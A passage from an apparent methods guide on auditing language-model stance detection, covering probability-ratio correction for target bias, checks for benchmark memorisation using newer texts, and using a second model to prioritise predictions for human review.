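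**Hiding the text.** If the model's interface reports probabilities, the auditor can use the answer without the text to correct the answer with it. Aiyappa and colleagues divided one by the other. In this invented example, the correction changes the answer from favour to against:

| | Favour | Against | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Text and target | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
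| Ratio | 0.83 | 1.33 | 1.00 |

The correction doesn't always improve results. With one wording of the prompt on P-Stance, it raised FlanT5-XXL's score for Trump from 74.1 to 80.5 but lowered its score for Biden from 82.4 to 80.9. A bias that appears when the text is hidden may also disappear when the model is given the text. Checking whether the model's errors on real texts lean in the same direction can show whether the bias persists.

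Newer texts make a fairer comparison with the old ones when they are collected in the same way, for the same targets where possible, and the same people label both sets. If people also do worse on the newer texts, those texts are probably harder. Adding a short factual description of recent events to the prompt helps separate memorisation from missing knowledge. If the model still scores lower on the newer texts after both checks, that is a reason to distrust the old benchmark score, though it doesn't prove that the model saw the answers.

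The auditor should settle on one prompt before running any of these checks, and repeat it unchanged to see how many answers vary between runs. The results apply to that prompt and model version, so changing either calls for a new run.

People will still have to read some of the predictions, and a second model can help choose which. In *B-CARE*, Sabbaghan and Caragea (2026) had Llama 3.3 rate the evidence for each label from 0 to 3 without seeing the first model's answer. The risk score is the highest rating among the other labels minus the rating of the predicted one. If the predicted label, "against", is rated 1 and the highest-rated alternative, "none", is rated 3, the risk is 2. Over four datasets and three models, the riskiest 20% of predictions contained 41% of the errors. Ranking by the first model's own uncertainty found 37%, but it ranked errors better than the second model did on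 tweets about COVID-19. It therefore makes sense to try uncertainty first where the first model's probabilities are available.
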